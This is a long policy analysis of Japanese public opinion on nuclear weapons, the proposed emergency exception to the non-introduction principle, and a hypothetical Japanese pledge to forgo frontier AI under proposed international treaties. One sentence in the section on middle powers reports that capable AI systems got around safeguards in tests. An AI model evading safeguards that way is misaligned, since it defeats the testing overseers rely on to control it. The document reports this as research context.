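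People can think the umbrella important and still doubt that it works. In the University of Tokyo's August 2025 survey, only 39 per cent agreed that American nuclear weapons protected Japan, about 30 per cent disagreed and the rest chose neither. The 39 per cent is far below Akiyama's 85 per cent partly because the survey offered a middle answer, but the question was also different.

### What happens when people read about threats

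In a survey experiment such as Akiyama's, researchers give randomly chosen groups different information and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups are random, a large enough difference between their answers can be attributed to the information. This is better evidence about the effect of threats than an ordinary poll, in which people who worry about China may differ from others in many ways.

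In *External Threats and Public Opinion*, Matsumura, Tago and Grieco (2023) tested whether bad news would make people want a Japanese bomb. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,700 people from 9 to 14 August 2019, just after the anniversaries of the bombings. Each person read one version of an invented newspaper editorial about Japan's security, with about 200 people per version. The versions differed in whether North Korea had resumed nuclear and missile tests, whether Japan could still rely on the United States, and whether South Korea might be moving towards its own bomb.

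Support for Japanese nuclear weapons was 21 per cent among people who read that nothing had changed and 28 per cent among those who read that all three things had gone wrong. If the editorials had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 9 per cent of the time, so the result is suggestive but not firm. Because the groups were small, the true effect could be between roughly zero and 15 percentage points.

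Bad news about North Korea alone also seemed to raise support, with similar uncertainty. Bad news about the United States alone, or about South Korea alone, made no clear difference. The South Korea result seems at odds with the CSIS survey of elites, in which a South Korean bomb looked like the development most likely to change minds. The public may think about South Korea less than officials do, and an effect of a few points could easily go undetected in a group of 200.

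The researchers expected the editorial that reminded people of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the three principles to reduce support for a bomb. Instead, average support was higher in that group than in any of the groups that read about security, though it did not exceed 33 per cent. The researchers suggest that some readers felt lectured and reacted against the message. If so, campaigners who rely on the memory of the bombings might put off some of the people they most need to persuade, but one surprising result from a single experiment is weak evidence.

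Women's support for a nuclear bomb rose from 9 per cent when nothing had changed to 18 per cent in the worst case, while men's rose from 35 to 37 per cent. But splitting the groups by gender leaves roughly 100 people in each half, so chance could account for much of the difference between these increases.

Another reason for caution is that many respondents seem to have read the editorials carelessly. Only 27 to 47 per cent answered the comprehension questions correctly. Excluding those who failed made almost no difference to the results. But a real crisis would dominate the news for weeks, and it might move opinion much more than an editorial that many people skimmed.

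People were more willing to have American nuclear weapons based outside Japan. In the worst case, 43 per cent supported stationing American nuclear missiles in Guam to defend Japan. The study also cites a 2017 poll by Genron NPO, a Japanese think tank, in which 52 per cent supported placing American warheads in South Korea but only 21 per cent supported placing them in Japan. The Japanese public seems to object partly to nuclear weapons in general and partly to having them nearby.

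### What happens when people read arguments

Baron, Gibbons and Herzog ran their own online experiment in the same week of August 2019, asking 1,333 people whether Japan should join the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The sample was designed to match the population by age, gender and prefecture. Everyone read a short description of the treaty. In the group of 260 who answered immediately afterwards, 75 per cent wanted Japan to join, 17.7 per cent were opposed and 7.3 per cent were undecided.

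Each of the other four groups first read an argument against joining:

- The treaty might undermine the American nuclear umbrella.
- It had no proper way of verifying that countries had disarmed.
- It might weaken the rules that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had established.
- Most people who had taken the survey opposed it, which was untrue, as the researchers explained afterwards.

None of these measurably changed support, which stayed between 72 and 75 per cent in every group. In a parallel experiment in the United States, the arguments about security and verification each cut support by nearly 20 points. Baron and colleagues conclude that Japanese officials have little power to turn the public against the treaty.

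The comparison with Americans makes this fairly convincing, because it shows that the arguments could change minds somewhere. But with about 260 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a shift of several points, about the size of the one Matsumura and colleagues found. The arguments were also short texts that respondents read only once. A prime minister who repeated them for months, with support from newspapers, might persuade more people.

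The two experiments also differed in that Baron and colleagues gave people reasons to reject a treaty, while Matsumura and colleagues told them that the world had become more dangerous. The Japanese public might plausibly pay little attention to officials' arguments but more to events. Perry World House's *East Asia's Nuclear Drift* describes a similar pattern, in which people become more supportive of deterrence and sometimes more open to discussing nuclear sharing as they perceive a greater threat, while most still oppose a Japanese bomb.

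Neither experiment tested the non-introduction principle, the one to which the government wants an exception, and both took place before Russia invaded Ukraine. Researchers could better inform the current debate by describing a crisis over Taiwan to respondents and asking whether Japan should let a nuclear-armed submarine dock.

### Change over time and between generations

Support for the principles remains high. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, a Yomiuri Shimbun poll found 80 per cent in favour of keeping them, according to Baron and colleagues. The 76 per cent found in summer 2026 is only slightly lower, even though North Korea has had nuclear weapons for twenty more years and China's arsenal has grown much larger. The two figures come from different pollsters, so the small drop means little.

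Support for Japan having nuclear weapons is harder to track. Genron's polls put it at 5 per cent in 2016 and 11 per cent in 2018, and the 2019 experiment put it at 21 per cent. The experiment's figure isn't directly comparable with Genron's, because it made people choose between yes and no, whereas 23 per cent of Genron's respondents in 2018 said they didn't know. The University of Tokyo has asked the same question repeatedly and found little change, with support at about 20 per cent in August 2024, 17 per cent in February 2025 and 18 per cent in August 2025.

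Differences in answer options can look like changes in opinion, as in polling on the ban treaty. Support for joining was 75 per cent in the 2019 experiment but about half in the University of Tokyo's 2025 survey, while opposition was around 18 per cent in both. Most of the difference is people who chose "neither", an option only the university's survey offered.

The university's next survey came in February 2026, shortly after the LDP's landslide. In *UTokyo ROLES Survey*, Goroku, Iida and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of 2,146 respondents opposed a Japanese bomb and the deployment of American nuclear weapons in Japan. Six months earlier they had put the opposition at about 60 per cent, so it may have weakened a little.

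Over the same six months, the share of people who thought relations with the United States were good rose from under 20 per cent to over 50 per cent. Opinion on nuclear weapons moved far less, which suggests that it doesn't depend much on how people see those relations. But trust that the United States would fight for Japan stayed fairly stable, so the surveys can't show what would happen if that trust collapsed, which is the situation that supporters of a Japanese bomb have in mind.

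Matsumura and colleagues found that age made no important difference to support for a bomb, and Baron and colleagues found similar support for the ban treaty at every age. These experiments give little reason to expect, as many people do, that opposition will fade as generations with no memory of the war replace older ones.

The Nippon Foundation's *18歳意識調査「第79回 –国家安全保障–」報告書* (2026) found that just under 30 per cent of 17- to 19-year-olds were open to changes in Japan's stance on nuclear weapons, about the same as in January 2023. The foundation warns that an internet survey may not represent everyone of that age, and it changed the layout of the answer screen between the two surveys. The clearest change was in the share answering "don't know" on defence spending, which rose by 12 points to 41 per cent. Teenagers seem less certain about security than before, which could make them easier to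 persuade in either direction.

### Legislators are moving faster than voters

In February 2026 a Mainichi Shimbun poll of lower house members found that 37 per cent favoured exploring nuclear sharing, up 12 points, though exploring it would not commit anyone to adopting it. A few months later, by contrast, 77 per cent of the public opposed pursuing nuclear sharing.

The rise doesn't necessarily mean that many politicians changed their minds. The LDP's landslide that month probably sent more supporters of nuclear sharing to the Diet, even if people voted for the party for other reasons. Matsumura and colleagues found in 2019 that LDP supporters were more likely than other people to favour a Japanese bomb, so a larger LDP majority could well bring in more legislators who want to reconsider nuclear policy. This can happen without much change in voters' opinions.

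## Threats, changes of government and the loosening of Japan's postwar limits

Legislators have moved further than voters since 2022. There are two main explanations for why the written exception advanced when it did. One is that Japan's neighbours have become more dangerous and its ally less dependable. The other is that different people now govern Japan. Which explanation is right affects what to expect of the three non-nuclear principles, because a pledge that weakens as threats grow is vulnerable to different events from one that depends on who is in the cabinet.

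### Three measures of durability

A pledge is durable if it holds when it becomes hard to keep. Its wording can stay the same, the country can keep doing what the wording requires, and others can keep trusting the country to do so. A pledge can hold in one of these ways but not another.

During the Cold War, the wording of the non-introduction principle became stricter, especially in the 1976 resolution, while American ships probably carried nuclear weapons into Japanese ports. After 1992, practice matched the wording because ordinary port calls no longer involved nuclear weapons. A written exception would change the wording immediately, but practice might never change if no emergency arises.

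Trust is the hardest of the three to measure. In *Japan's security policy under Prime Minister Takaichi*, Gaens (2026) writes that China sees Takaichi's agenda as confirmation that Japan's postwar constraints are steadily eroding. In *Takaichi's claim on nuclear policy wording*, Sun (2026) quotes a Chinese expert who warns that weakening the non-introduction principle could "hollow out" the whole policy.

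These statements are weak evidence of lost trust. Chinese state media would probably say much the same about any Japanese government building up its forces, and Beijing was already furious with Takaichi over Taiwan. Changes in behaviour would be stronger evidence, such as South Korean politicians citing Japan's exception to argue for their own bomb.

### What the threats amount to

Threat pressure is pressure to loosen a pledge because of hostile neighbours or doubt about an ally's protection, and Japan faces both kinds.

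China's arsenal has changed the most. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) put the figure at roughly 600 in July. The same two researchers led both counts, so the difference is probably due to rounding.

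According to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026), China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, and the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach that number from 620, China would have to add between 75 and 95 a year, compared with about 20 in 2025. Outside estimates are rough, though. China's launchers have multiplied faster than its warheads, and Kristensen and Korda think it already has more intercontinental missile launchers than either Russia or the United States.

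Zhang argues from Chinese sources that the size of China's nuclear force has always depended on whom its leaders saw as their main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and today it is presumably the United States. This offers Japan little reassurance, because a force built to deter the United States could also keep it out of a war in Asia. Albessard adds that some Chinese medium-range missiles can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, so a country under attack could not tell which was coming.

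Kristensen and Korda estimate that North Korea has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 90. It has tested six nuclear devices since 2006. In 2022 it adopted a doctrine that lets it use nuclear weapons before an enemy has attacked.

Russia's stockpile of about 4,400 usable warheads is far larger, but it was already huge before 2022. Since then Russia has made nuclear threats during its invasion of Ukraine, allied itself with North Korea and stepped up exercises with China near Japan. In February 2026 New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired without a replacement.

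Doubts about the United States have grown since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Albessard mentions his administration's emphasis on the Western Hemisphere, talk of a "G2" in which the United States and China would settle matters between them, and a security strategy of November 2025 that left out North Korea's denuclearisation. In one poll, 77% of respondents did not think the United States would protect Japan (瀬木, 2026, *｢アメリカは日本を守ってくれる？｣77％が｢そう思わない｣*). In another, more than a quarter called the United States the greatest danger to world peace (Ziegler, 2026, *Immer mehr Menschen in Japan halten die USA für eine Gefahr*).

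Other evidence is more reassuring. The University of Tokyo's surveys found that trust in the United States to fight for Japan was fairly stable, and Washington reaffirmed its nuclear guarantee to Japan and South Korea in September 2025.

These pressures also favor different policies. Fear of China is a reason to work more closely with American nuclear forces. Doubt about the United States could be too, if people hope closer ties would commit it to Japan's defense, but it could equally make them want a Japanese bomb or better relations with Beijing. Someone who thinks the United States is the greatest danger to peace is unlikely to want its nuclear missiles in Yokosuka. So even a precise measure of threat pressure wouldn't predict which policy Japan would choose.

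### Comparing 2022 with 2025–26

Threats alone do not explain the timing, since they would have led Japan to loosen the principles in 2022. That year, Russia invaded Ukraine in February, China rehearsed a blockade of Taiwan in August and North Korea adopted its new doctrine. Yet the LDP dropped the idea of nuclear sharing within three weeks of Abe's remarks. The exception advanced three years later, after a slower build-up of threats and under a very different government.

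| | 2022 | October 2025 to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | Fumio Kishida, from Hiroshima | Sanae Takaichi, a long-standing critic of the non-introduction principle |
| LDP's partner | Komeito, which opposed any change | Ishin, which wanted a review |
| Main new pressure | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Doubts about the United States, and China's growing arsenal |
| Proposal | A debate on nuclear sharing | A written exception for emergencies |
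| Outcome | Dropped by March | Still undecided on 6 December 2026 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because nuclear sharing is a much bigger step than an emergency exception. The National Security Strategy of December 2022 is a closer match. Takaichi had already called that spring for the party to discuss an exception, and the war in Ukraine had been going on for ten months, but Kishida's cabinet still promised in the strategy that the policy of observing the principles would not change.

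In 2022 the same cabinet committed Japan to spending 2 per cent of GDP on security and to buying missiles that could strike enemy territory. So the pressure from threats was strong enough to overturn other old limits, but the government chose not to loosen the non-nuclear principles.

Shigeru Ishiba left the principles alone during his year as prime minister, although he had raised nuclear sharing shortly before taking office in October 2024 and governed through the first nine months of Trump's second term. But he depended on Komeito and had lost his majority in the lower house, so he was in no position to challenge the principles. No revision of the strategy was due either, which makes his year in office a weaker test of whether they would hold.

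Komeito left the coalition in October 2025 after 26 years, mainly over the LDP's handling of a political funding scandal. The change of partner therefore had little to do with China or North Korea, which helps separate the effect of changes of government from that of outside threats. Takaichi became prime minister that month with Ishin's support, and by November she was declining to promise that the wording on the non-nuclear principles would stay.

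The LDP won the lower-house election of 8 February 2026 in a landslide. Takenaka (2026), in *Takaichi's Security Agenda After the Landslide Election*, counts 316 of the 465 seats for the LDP and 36 for its coalition partner, Ishin. Parties reluctant to revise Japan's security policy fell from 202 seats to 59. The coalition still lacked a majority in the upper house, but it didn't need one to loosen the principles, because that requires no new law.

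The landslide probably explains why Takaichi could continue the review at so little risk, but not why it began, since she had already refused to commit herself three months before the election. Takenaka attributes the victory largely to her promise of economic growth through public investment, so it is little evidence that voters supported nuclear port calls.

Komeito usually bargained over changes to defence policy and then agreed to them. It was in government when Abe's cabinet allowed collective self-defence in 2014 and when Kishida's cabinet adopted counterstrike weapons in 2022. That time the LDP needed several rounds of talks to win it over, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling coalition to discuss year-end security policy revision* (2026). Komeito might eventually have accepted a narrow exception to the non-nuclear principles as well, though its supporters care more about nuclear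 weapons than about most defence questions.

Ishin pulls the LDP the other way, and Takaichi's office seems to have encouraged it. Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026) cites a Mainichi Shimbun report that the Prime Minister's Office had asked Ishin to "go a step further" on the principles. An Ishin source said the LDP had "all sorts of baggage" and couldn't say certain things itself.

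Senior Ishin figures also privately discussed the wording with Kazuhisa Shimada, a former senior defence official, and adopted his views almost word for word. They kept in touch with the chief cabinet secretary and with Sadamasa Oue, Takaichi's special adviser on security. This account relies on unnamed people in one party, who may have wanted to make the party look important. If it is right, the June 2026 call for a review was partly the prime minister's own position, passed back to her through her coalition partner.

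A prime minister's personal views also matter more than they did in Sato's time. Takenaka describes how electoral reform in 1994 weakened backbenchers, reforms in 2001 gave the prime minister legal authority to initiate policy, and the National Security Council, created in 2013, centralised decisions on defence. Most of the LDP's factions, which used to restrain their leader, dissolved in 2024. The party can now quickly make a change that would once have taken years to agree on, if its leader wants it.

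### The case that threats and the new missile explain it

The competing explanation is that the 2022 proposal came too early and that pressure kept building afterward. Before its build-up, China had hundreds fewer warheads. Few Japanese doubted Joe Biden's commitment as much as they later doubted Trump's, and one shock in Europe might not be enough to overturn a policy more than fifty years old. On this view, Takaichi's government happened to be in office when the pressure became too great.

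The SLCM-N strengthens this reading. A port-call exception would have had little practical use in 2022, when the Biden administration was trying to cancel the missile. The Mainichi report that described the pressure on Ishin also named the missile as one reason for the review, and gave its range as 2,000 to 2,500 kilometres and its deployment date as after 2032. Visits by submarines carrying the missile would be a problem for a Japanese government of any party.

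But the missile doesn't explain why the decision had to come in 2026. On the 2022 strategy's schedule, an ordinary revision would have come around 2032, roughly when the first missiles are due. Takaichi chose to revise it early and, according to Gaens, justified this by citing new forms of warfare and the need to prepare for a long conflict. A defender of the timing could answer that Japan and the United States need several years to agree on procedures, and that since the government was already revising the documents for other reasons, it made sense to address the missile too.

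Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two readings:

- **When the drafting began.** Defence or foreign ministry papers proposing an exception before October 2025 would suggest that threats or the missile were driving it. If the first drafts came after Takaichi took office, the change of government would look more important.
- **Whether the United States asked.** An American request for access would point to a military need. Without one, the initiative was probably Japanese.
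- **What the exception covers.** A text limited to port calls by submarines would fit the SLCM-N closely. A general permission for "nuclear weapons" would fit Takaichi's older view that the principle is unrealistic.
- **What a later government does.** If a coalition that included Komeito removed the exception while China's arsenal kept growing, that would be strong evidence that the governing parties matter more.

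Most of this evidence isn't public yet, but what is public suggests that the change of government explains the timing better than foreign threats do. Komeito left the ruling coalition over political funding, Takaichi had wanted the change for years, and her position shifted the government's language within weeks. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China's nuclear arsenal grew only about 3 per cent during 2025.

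The idea had serious supporters because of the threats Japan faced. Without China's build-up or the doubts about Trump, Takaichi would have found it much harder to persuade her party that the question was worth the trouble.

### How other postwar limits gave way

Japan adopted several other limits on its military after the war, and governments have since loosened four of the best known. These cases give some idea of where a written exception might lead.

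| Limit | When it loosened | How | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on arms exports, 1967 and 1976 | 1983, 2014 and April 2026 | Government and cabinet decisions | Restrictions on sales to countries at war |
| Defence spending below 1% of GDP, 1976 | 1987 in policy, 2022 in practice | Cabinet decisions | Nothing |
| Bar on collective self-defence | 2014 | A new cabinet reading of the Constitution, then laws in 2015 | The text of Article 9, and conditions on using force |
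| Avoidance of counterstrike weapons | December 2022 | Cabinet approval of the three security documents | The defence-only policy and the ban on striking first |

The arms-export ban is the closest parallel. Sato announced it in 1967, the same year as the non-nuclear principles. It also had three parts, barring exports to communist countries, countries under United Nations embargoes, and countries involved in conflicts or likely to be. In 1976 Takeo Miki's government extended it, in principle, to all other countries.

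The exceptions to Japan's limits on arms exports began in 1983, when Yasuhiro Nakasone's government let Japan transfer military technology to the United States. Later governments approved others, including patrol boats for Indonesia. In 2014 Abe's cabinet replaced the old rules with ones that allowed exports of equipment for five purposes: rescue, transport, warning, surveillance and minesweeping. On 21 April 2026 Takaichi's cabinet removed the five-purpose limit and in principle allowed exports of lethal weapons to countries that have signed an agreement with Japan. It kept some restrictions, such as those on exports to countries at war.

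Japan's arms export rules are still called "three principles", although they now mostly permit what the originals forbade. Over 43 years, arms sales went from being allowed only as an exception to being allowed by default. In a poll that summer, 53 per cent wanted the government to keep the ban or reconsider the change, according to Xinhua. Threats were only part of the motive, since Takenaka says the LDP also wanted to help the defence industry grow and to strengthen ties with friendly countries.

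With defence spending, by contrast, the practice outlasted the formal limit. Miki's cabinet set the limit at 1 per cent in 1976, and Nakasone's formally dropped it when preparing the 1987 budget. Spending stayed close to 1 per cent for another three decades, partly out of habit and partly because money was short. Kishida's cabinet ended the practice in 2022, and by 2026 the initial defence budget had reached about 9 trillion yen, up from 5.2 trillion four years earlier.

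Collective self-defence means using force to help another country under attack. Governments had long read Article 9 as allowing Japan to fight only if Japan itself was attacked. Abe's cabinet changed that reading in 2014 without amending the Constitution, and the Diet passed laws to put the new reading into effect the next year. Japan can use force to help another country only if, among other conditions, the attack on that country threatens Japan's survival.

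Nobody had settled what would meet that condition, although it sounded strict. In November 2025 Takaichi said that a Chinese move against Taiwan, including a naval blockade, could qualify. China responded by discouraging tourism to Japan, stopping imports of Japanese seafood and restricting exports of rare earths, according to Gaens. The word "emergency" in a nuclear exception could cause the same trouble.

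But governments don't always act when the law allows them to. When Trump asked Japan in March 2026 to send ships to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz, Takaichi was reluctant, even though the 2015 laws gave her government more room to use force abroad. Japan might similarly adopt an exception to its non-nuclear principles and then refuse the first American request.

In 2022, Kishida's cabinet approved counterstrike weapons, which are missiles that can hit an enemy's territory after it has attacked. The cabinet kept the ban on striking first and the policy of maintaining forces only for defence. Japan has since ordered up to 400 American Tomahawk missiles, and in March 2026 it deployed the first of its own improved Type 12 missiles, which should have a range of more than 1,000 kilometres.

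The rules for using these weapons have lagged behind. Albessard notes that it isn't clear whether the Diet would authorise strikes on Chinese territory, when in a war Japan would launch them, or how it would coordinate with American forces. A nuclear exception approved in a hurry could likewise take effect long before anyone has agreed on its conditions.

Japan has usually loosened these limits by keeping the principle and adding exceptions or a new interpretation. It did so for three of the four, but not for the spending cap. The cabinet made the main decision every time, and only collective self-defence required legislation. The plan for a written exception fits this pattern closely, although the government was also considering deleting the principles from the preamble to the arms-export rules.

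These examples make Japanese limits look weaker than they are, because people remember the ones that changed. The Constitution has not been amended since 1947, despite decades of LDP efforts, probably in part because an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both houses and a referendum. The first two non-nuclear principles have also survived, partly because of the Atomic Energy Basic Act and the NPT. Most of the limits that were loosened were ones a cabinet could change alone, and a cabinet could also change the non-introduction principle alone.

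### Why the principles survived 1964 and 2006

The strongest evidence that Japan's nuclear restraint can withstand threats is that Japan did not build a bomb after China first tested one in October 1964 or after North Korea did in October 2006.

In the first case, the threat came before the pledge. President Johnson had guaranteed Japan's defense, so Japan could adopt a stricter pledge even as the threat grew. But the pledge was strict only in its wording. Japan didn't ask whether visiting ships carried nuclear weapons, and so avoided having to choose between its principle and American protection.

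In 2006 Abe was in his first term as prime minister, governing in coalition with Komeito. Shoichi Nakagawa, then the LDP's policy chief, called for a debate on nuclear weapons, much as Abe would in 2022. Abe's government kept the non-nuclear principles, and the debate faded.

That episode tested the first two principles, against possessing and producing nuclear weapons, more than the third, against allowing them into Japan. No American commander was asking to bring a nuclear missile into Yokosuka, so Japan gave up almost nothing by upholding the third.

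Japan's pledge was easy to keep after 1992 partly because the United States promised that year not to develop a nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missile. Kristensen and Korda describe the new missile, the SLCM-N, as a direct violation of that promise. Once US submarines carry it, the United States may want them to visit Japan. Japan would then have to uphold its non-introduction principle against its ally's wishes, which it has never openly done.

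## What a Japanese pledge to forgo frontier AI would mean

A Japanese pledge to forgo frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is hypothetical. Nobody appears to have asked Japan for one, and the government doesn't appear to have offered. The pledge is still worth defining because the three non-nuclear principles are a rare case of a rich country giving up a powerful technology while depending on an ally that keeps it. Some researchers want governments to limit AI in a similar way.

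### Three principles for AI

A pledge that copied the nuclear one would have three parts:

- **Not possessing.** Nobody in Japan would hold the weights of a frontier model. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. Anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model.
- **Not producing.** Nobody in Japan would train a model with more than a set amount of computing. Researchers measure this in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, added up over the whole training run.
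- **Not introducing.** No foreign company would run a frontier model in a Japanese data centre, even if it kept the weights under its own control.

Possession and introduction differ in who controls the weights. If an American company ran its model on its own servers near Tokyo, the model would be in Japan, but no Japanese organisation would possess it, just as Japan would not possess American bombs in an American depot on Japanese soil.

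Even with all three principles in force, people in Japan could keep using foreign models over the internet. The models could run on servers in the United States, for example, with only text crossing the Pacific. This is the nearest equivalent to the nuclear umbrella, since Japan would benefit from a technology that another country keeps outside Japanese territory. However, Japanese companies would use the models all day, while an ally's nuclear weapons serve their purpose without being fired.

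| Form of the pledge | Train a frontier model? | Download one? | Let a foreign company host one in Japan? | Use one over the internet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No production | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No production or possession | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| All three principles | No | No | No | Yes |
| All three, plus a ban on use | No | No | No | No |

A ban on using frontier AI would go well beyond the nuclear precedent. It would resemble leaving the American nuclear umbrella, and the government would have to block foreign services that its citizens pay for.

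The non-introduction principle would probably cause the most argument, as it has with nuclear weapons. Cloud companies move work between data centres as demand changes, so an American company might run a model in Tokyo for one night and delete it in the morning. Japan would have to decide whether this counted as introduction, as it has had to do with submarines that dock for three days. It might again depend on an American organisation to disclose what was there.

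The public would barely notice this principle, because answers from servers in California arrive almost as fast as answers from Tokyo. It would greatly affect hospitals, banks and ministries that have to keep their data in Japan. The Self-Defense Forces would have to send secrets abroad or do without the best models.

### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

To keep its nuclear promises, the Japanese government mostly has to restrain itself and the American forces it hosts, since no Japanese company sells nuclear weapons. AI is a general-purpose commercial technology, so a pledge to forgo frontier AI would restrict companies, universities and people with a powerful computer at home. A Diet resolution doesn't bind any of them, so the pledge would need a law from the start, unlike the non-introduction principle, which has lasted for decades without one.

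Japan can also separate peaceful from military uses of atomic energy, at least roughly, as the Atomic Energy Basic Act does. But the same AI model can write one company's software and find security flaws in another's. A pledge that allowed only peaceful uses of frontier models would restrict how people used the technology, but Japan would not have given it up.

Another difference is that AI models can be copied, unlike the plutonium that inspectors in Japan count by the kilogram. A model's weights are a file, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines three goals for inspectors: finding the computers used for AI, checking that known computers aren't doing a large training run, and confirming that the results of safety tests are genuine. The first two would help to verify that Japan was not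 producing frontier models, but none of the three would show whether someone in Japan had a copy of one.

Finally, what counts as frontier AI changes over time, unlike what counts as an atomic bomb. A leading model from 2024 is no longer a frontier model. If the pledge covered only the best models of the day, Japan could adopt each of them a year or so later, so it would be giving up early access more than the technology itself. A fixed limit on computing, which the main proposals for an international agreement use, would be a real sacrifice, because Japan would fall further behind every year if other countries did not accept the same limit.

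### What a treaty would ask of Japan

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it can be made safe. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

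The upper limit is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit, and that gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI lets anyone download, took about five times the limit. The limit would also affect Japanese developers. In 2024, the Tokyo company Preferred Networks trained PLaMo-100B, a model with 100 billion parameters that was never close to the frontier, on 2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token, that took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly over the limit.

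To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and keep any group larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so cheating with a small hidden cluster would be slow. But the same cluster could pass 10²² FLOP in about a week, so the chip rule would be much less useful for catching smaller runs that need approval but don't have it.

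For Japan this would mean giving inspectors continuing physical access to its AI data centres, at least until engineers can build reliable monitoring into the chips. Japan accepted international inspectors at its nuclear plants long ago, but data centres, unlike those plants, hold the private data of thousands of companies.

The coalition would also restrict research, because better algorithms let developers get more out of the same computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives decentralised training as an example of research that a government might ban because it endangers verification. A Japanese laboratory that learned to train one model across hundreds of small sites could help others avoid the monitored data centres. The paper doesn't settle which research should be illegal, which is the question that would matter most to Japanese universities.

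In return, Japan could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues also suggest offering members security and access to computing for permitted uses, and they mention economic sanctions for countries that need a stronger incentive. The coalition would control exports of chips and the supplies used to make them, which would matter to Japan as a major supplier of chipmaking equipment and materials. That position might also give Japan some influence, because states with "specific leverage over AI development" could later join the governing council, which would start with only the United States and China.

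This agreement would be more equal than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in one way, because the United States and China would stop training frontier models too. It would also gain time, which a Japanese pledge alone could not do. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China would gain perhaps six months before a Chinese company caught up. Japan isn't ahead of either country, so a Japanese pause would gain none. Its value would depend on the example it set, or on what other governments gave Japan in exchange.

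*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a similar system with an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries that can make advanced chips would negotiate the agreement, so Japan might take part from the start if Rapidus, the chipmaker its government is funding, succeeds. The owners of large computing facilities would report their use to their own government and to the agency, and eventually the hardware would send this data directly. The agency could lower the limit as algorithms improved, so Japan would be accepting future limits as well as the first one. Members would get technical help with their AI systems, while countries that stayed out would lose access to the best chips, which would be very hard for Japan.

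Other strategists would leave Japan much freer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on deterrence among the AI powers. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It also recommends that states keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors and compete by using AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces. Japan would have to guard its chips and any model weights it held, but a pledge to forgo frontier AI would work against the advice to compete.

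One argument for a pledge follows from that strategy. If a country has no frontier project, its rivals have nothing to sabotage. Hosting an ally's project might make it a target, as the *hibakusha* say of hosting nuclear weapons. This risk applies mainly to data centres where a company trains its next model. An enemy would have less reason to attack one that runs existing models for customers, although in a war it might not distinguish between the two kinds.

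### What middle powers can do

Most countries are in Japan's position. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a place that has no frontier developer and can't regulate how frontier models are made, but can influence how companies deploy them and what developers must prove about them. On this view, Japan's leverage comes from being a large market. It would lose some of that leverage by refusing to host the models, and nearly all of it by refusing to use them.

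Leicht, cited in the same paper, argues that middle powers never had much chance of restraining frontier development through their own laws and that trying is now counterproductive. He is equally critical of their urge for technological sovereignty, which he thinks leaves them on a "permanent periphery". A pledge could well leave Japan there too. Japan has no frontier developer and was unlikely to get one. A supporter might therefore see a pledge as a way to gain something by giving up little, but other governments would have little reason to offer much in return.

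In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models, and possibly an international body to oversee them, rather than abstention (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives as a reason that capable AI systems had recently got around safeguards in tests. A country that followed this approach would need people who could examine frontier models closely, which is easier if the country can hold or host the models.

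### The diplomacy of late 2026

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron presented on 9 November, is closer to that approach than to a treaty with limits. Its signatories promise to develop common methods of evaluating frontier models, publish results that aren't sensitive, and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers promise to be able to shut their models down, including during training. The text contains no limit on computing and no commitment to go without a model, and it describes its aim as AI that is "widely available to all". Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the call contains no shared risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

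Sources conflict on whether Japan signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, not including Japan, though it includes the Tokyo company Sakana AI and describes the list as still open. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine countries, including Japan, but omits Sakana AI. A day later, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that Takaichi had not signed. Japan probably joined shortly after the meeting, and Ziegler probably relied on the earlier list, but the Dutch list could be wrong.

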